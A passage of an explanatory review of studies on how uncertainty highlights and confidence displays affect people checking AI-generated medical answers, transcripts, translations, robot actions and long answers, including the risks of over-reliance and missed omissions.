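Automatic tests can check code, but someone checking a medical answer has to look for other evidence. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, studied how different displays affect that search. They recruited 275 people in the United States and analysed results from the 192 who passed the screening and attention checks. None had a medical occupation, and most were university graduates. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the model's answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

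Each participant saw one of four displays, with 48 people in each group:

- The control group saw the answer without any uncertainty information.
- The word display shaded words red according to their token probabilities. Hovering over a word showed its value, and a slider limited the shading to words above a chosen level of uncertainty.
- The step display was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with the model's stated uncertainty about each.
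- The answer display was a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer.

| Average result | No uncertainty shown | Words | Steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67% | 73% | 67% | 66% |
| Gave the right answer | 66% | 65% | 65% | 62% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

People agreed with the model more often when they saw the word display, whether or not the model was right. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the model was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. Because the model was wrong half the time, these changes nearly cancelled out and people's accuracy hardly changed.

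Most words in a wrong answer can still have high probabilities, so mostly unshaded text may have reassured people. However, the overall rise in agreement was significant only at the 5% level, and the study tested about ten measures for each of three displays, so the rise could be a false positive.

The step display didn't increase agreement, but with it people checked other sources less. The rate of clicking links fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and the rate of web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. (The paper treats both as shares of questions, but one confidence interval for link clicks extends above 100%, so the link figures may count clicks instead.) One participant hadn't checked because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the display instead of outside evidence.

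The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because the word-level display used token probabilities and the other two used the model's stated uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by arguing that each level needs its own method in practice. The questions were also hard for people without medical training. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right.

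### Transcripts and translations

Checking a transcript should be easier, because the recording contains the right answer. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) began by measuring how well word-level confidence identified errors in nine speech-recognition systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, which is as good as many of the results for language models.

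Even at the best threshold for each recording, the marks were not very accurate. Amazon's system had an AUROC of 0.87, but only 52% of the words it would have marked were wrong, and it would have caught only 56% of the errors. Most words in a transcript are right, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false marks.

The researchers then asked 36 native German speakers to each correct three transcripts produced by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. Participants edited while the audio played and couldn't replay it. One transcript had no underlines, one had wavy underlines on about 4% of words, and one had them on 13% to 21%. Participants' corrections reduced the error rate by 47%, 48% and 45% respectively, and the underlines made no significant difference.

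When few words were underlined, the odds that participants edited an error were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. When many words were underlined, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. Whisper's error rate on these transcripts was about 6%, so at least half of the words underlined in the denser version must have been correct.

The marks may have drawn attention away from unmarked errors, which would explain why people corrected no more in total. Suppose a reader finds 50 of 100 errors in an unmarked text. With marks on 60 of the errors, the same reader might find 48 of those but only 2 of the other 40, for the same total of 50. Alternatively, the underlined errors may have been easier to notice anyway. The results might not apply to editors who can pause the recording.

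Even accurate highlights may not save time. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no highlights. A second saw highlights based on how much the translation model's token logprobs varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. A third saw highlights from a model trained on human-marked errors, and a fourth saw highlights on the words that at least two of three other professionals had changed.

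None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, not even those based on other professionals' corrections. Editing speed depended more on the individual translator than on the highlights. Highlights were associated with faster editing into Italian but made little difference for Dutch, and editing took longer when more of the text was highlighted. Two thirds of the translators who had highlights worked up to three times faster with them on social media posts, but the same share were up to twice as slow with them on medical abstracts. The comparisons for social media posts and medical abstracts are uncertain because the translators edited different documents with and without highlights, and each group had only three translators per language.

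Sarti and colleagues inserted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations, to test how carefully people checked. Translators found most of the errors with each of the three kinds of highlights. An operator could test for alert fatigue the same way, by adding a few known errors to a review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### A robot that asks for help

For some systems, human review after the output is too late. A robot's mistake, such as knocking over a pot, is harder to undo than a wrong word in a text. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) presents a monitor that detects when a robot should stop and ask for help.

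The robot runs on π0-FAST, a model that receives camera images and a written instruction and generates tokens that encode movements. At each step, the model generates a short sequence of movements, and the monitor works as follows:

1. For each token, compute the entropy, the negative logprob and LogTokU's two uncertainty scores.
2. Feed these values, in order, to a small neural network trained to recognise when the robot needs help.
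3. If the network's output is high enough, request help. Otherwise carry out the movements.

Karli and colleagues trained one version on an expert's judgment of whether the movement at each step contributed to the task. They trained another on whether each run succeeded or failed, which is quicker to label but doesn't identify the step that went wrong. The main dataset had 160 runs of four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot or putting a pot in the sink.

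The version trained on the step labels had a precision of 80% and a recall of 78% on them. A single entropy threshold, set by conformal calibration to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help, had a recall of 82% but a precision of only 32%, so about two thirds of its requests for help were unnecessary.

The network's advantage may come partly from the order of the tokens. But it also had more signals than the entropy threshold and learned from labelled examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much the order contributed.

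When the researchers moved the objects or introduced new ones, the network's recall fell from 78% to 43%, and its precision was 73%. In an unfamiliar setting, where a robot may need help most, the network would therefore have missed more than half of the steps at which the robot needed help.

A separate test measured how often and how early each monitor requested help. The entropy threshold here used outcome labels for its calibration.

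| Monitor | Requests per successful run | Requests per failed run | First request in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on steps | 0.71 | 7.1 | Step 5.6 |
| Network trained on outcomes | 0.12 | 1.6 | Step 7.9 |
| Entropy threshold | 0.46 | 1.7 | Step 6.9 |

Over 100 successful runs, a supervisor would get about 71 requests from the network trained on steps and 12 from the one trained on outcomes. The extra interruptions bring earlier warnings when a run is going to fail. Which network is better depends on whether the robot could cause harm and how many robots one person supervises.

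The test had no human helpers, so it can't show whether help would have arrived in time or made the task succeed. The seven requests in a typical failed run also overstate a supervisor's workload, because the supervisor would normally step in after the first.

### Missing text and unmarked text

A highlight cannot mark missing text. One of the programs in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues lacked code for a special case. The edit model highlighted an unwanted "0" elsewhere in the program, and deleting it was enough to pass every automatic test. Three of the nine people with edit-model highlights submitted the program without handling the special case, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. People with edit-model highlights submitted soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average. This may be a sign of over-reliance, but there were too few of them to tell.

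Omissions are common in speech recognition too. Kuhn and colleagues excluded 7,489 missing words from their analysis because a word that isn't in the transcript has no confidence score. Going by the systems' average error rates, the missing words made up about one in six errors.

Readers may also assume that unmarked text is correct. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool for highlighting fallacies in web texts, connects this to the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some content make people overestimate the accuracy of the rest. One participant raised this concern about the tool's highlights. Several of the programmers interviewed by Vasconcelos and colleagues also took a lack of highlights as a sign that the code was right.

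*SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes a way to score the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that people may think someone has checked the unhighlighted parts, and that this is most dangerous when a model repeats the same false claim in every sample. A gap monitor carries the same risk because it also leaves confident errors unmarked.

An interface can make checked text look different from unchecked text. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants saw search answers with coloured text. Green meant that Google had found similar content, orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant, and other text had no colour. Readers could tell supported statements from unchecked ones. However, the colours depend on outside evidence, so a large probability gap can't justify a green mark.

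Marks that indicate support can also make people too trusting. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that highlights the facts in a question that an answer relies on, and warns that these highlights could lead people to accept wrong answers. The researchers had another model rate each highlight so that doubtful ones could be made fainter. It gave low ratings to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right answers. But it gave high ratings to 73% of the highlights in wrong answers, so most of these would keep their full colour.

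Making people more sceptical doesn't necessarily make them rely on the model less. In a test of *PaperTrail* (2026), which shows the claims in an answer alongside evidence from research papers, 26 participants reported less trust in the language model than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on its answers didn't change significantly. An operator should therefore measure how many errors people catch instead of asking how much they trust the system.

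### Making the marks more useful

Highlighting whole words avoids marking meaningless fragments. Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the logprobs of a word's tokens, which can hide uncertainty about the first token, as in the "Barack" example. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025), which presents LogTokU, avoids this by using the highest uncertainty of any token in the word.

LogTokU's display also removes the colour from words with below-average uncertainty for that response. This reduces clutter, but almost every response has some words above its average, so even a correct answer gets marked. A fixed threshold can leave a good answer unmarked, though it may cover a doubtful one in colour.

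The programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues disliked dense marks. One ignored the probability highlights, saying there were so many that they became noise. Participants generally preferred no suggestion to one with many highlights. They also disliked exact percentages, because they didn't know what to do with them, but several liked darker shading for greater uncertainty. They rejected a single score for the whole program because it wouldn't help them find the error. Some suggested marking lines or blocks of code instead of individual tokens, which would leave fewer marks to check and still show where to look.

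Showing the alternative token can make a mark easier to judge. If a reviewer hovers over "large" and sees "big", the choice is clearly only about wording. In the football puzzle, hovering over "left" would show "right", so the reviewer would know what to check. The programmers weren't keen on alternatives for single tokens, since they could type small corrections faster themselves, but they thought alternatives for whole lines or blocks could be useful.

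Showing alternatives is probably more useful when the reviewer has the source to hand. *Where the Readings Disagree* (Mattingly, 2026) describes an app for transcribing medieval manuscripts that puts the page image next to the text. A small model reads the page five times with random sampling, and the app colours the words on which the readings differ. Clicking a word lists all the readings and how often each occurred, so a scholar can compare them with the handwriting. The app also underlines places where some readings contain extra text, which may reveal an omission.

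On a tenth-century Latin page, all five readings agreed on 71 of 96 words, and 11 words had less than 50% agreement. A scholar could check those 11 first. The app uses disagreement between readings instead of token probabilities, so it misses errors that every reading shares, as other sampling methods do.

Longer texts may need marks on claims and on the connections between them. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to read long answers from a language model and highlight anything they doubted. The readers highlighted single words, sentences and whole passages, but also statements that didn't fit together. One reader questioned how something first observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. A token-level mark on either date wouldn't show that the two statements contradict each other.

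Mei and colleagues built a system that groups doubtful content into items to inspect, puts the most important first, explains the concern and suggests what to do. They tested it with 18 people who had limited time or effort to check an answer before passing it on. The participants checked more efficiently and reported a lower workload than with ordinary confidence marks. The system changed the grouping, order, explanations and suggestions together, so the test can't show which helped.
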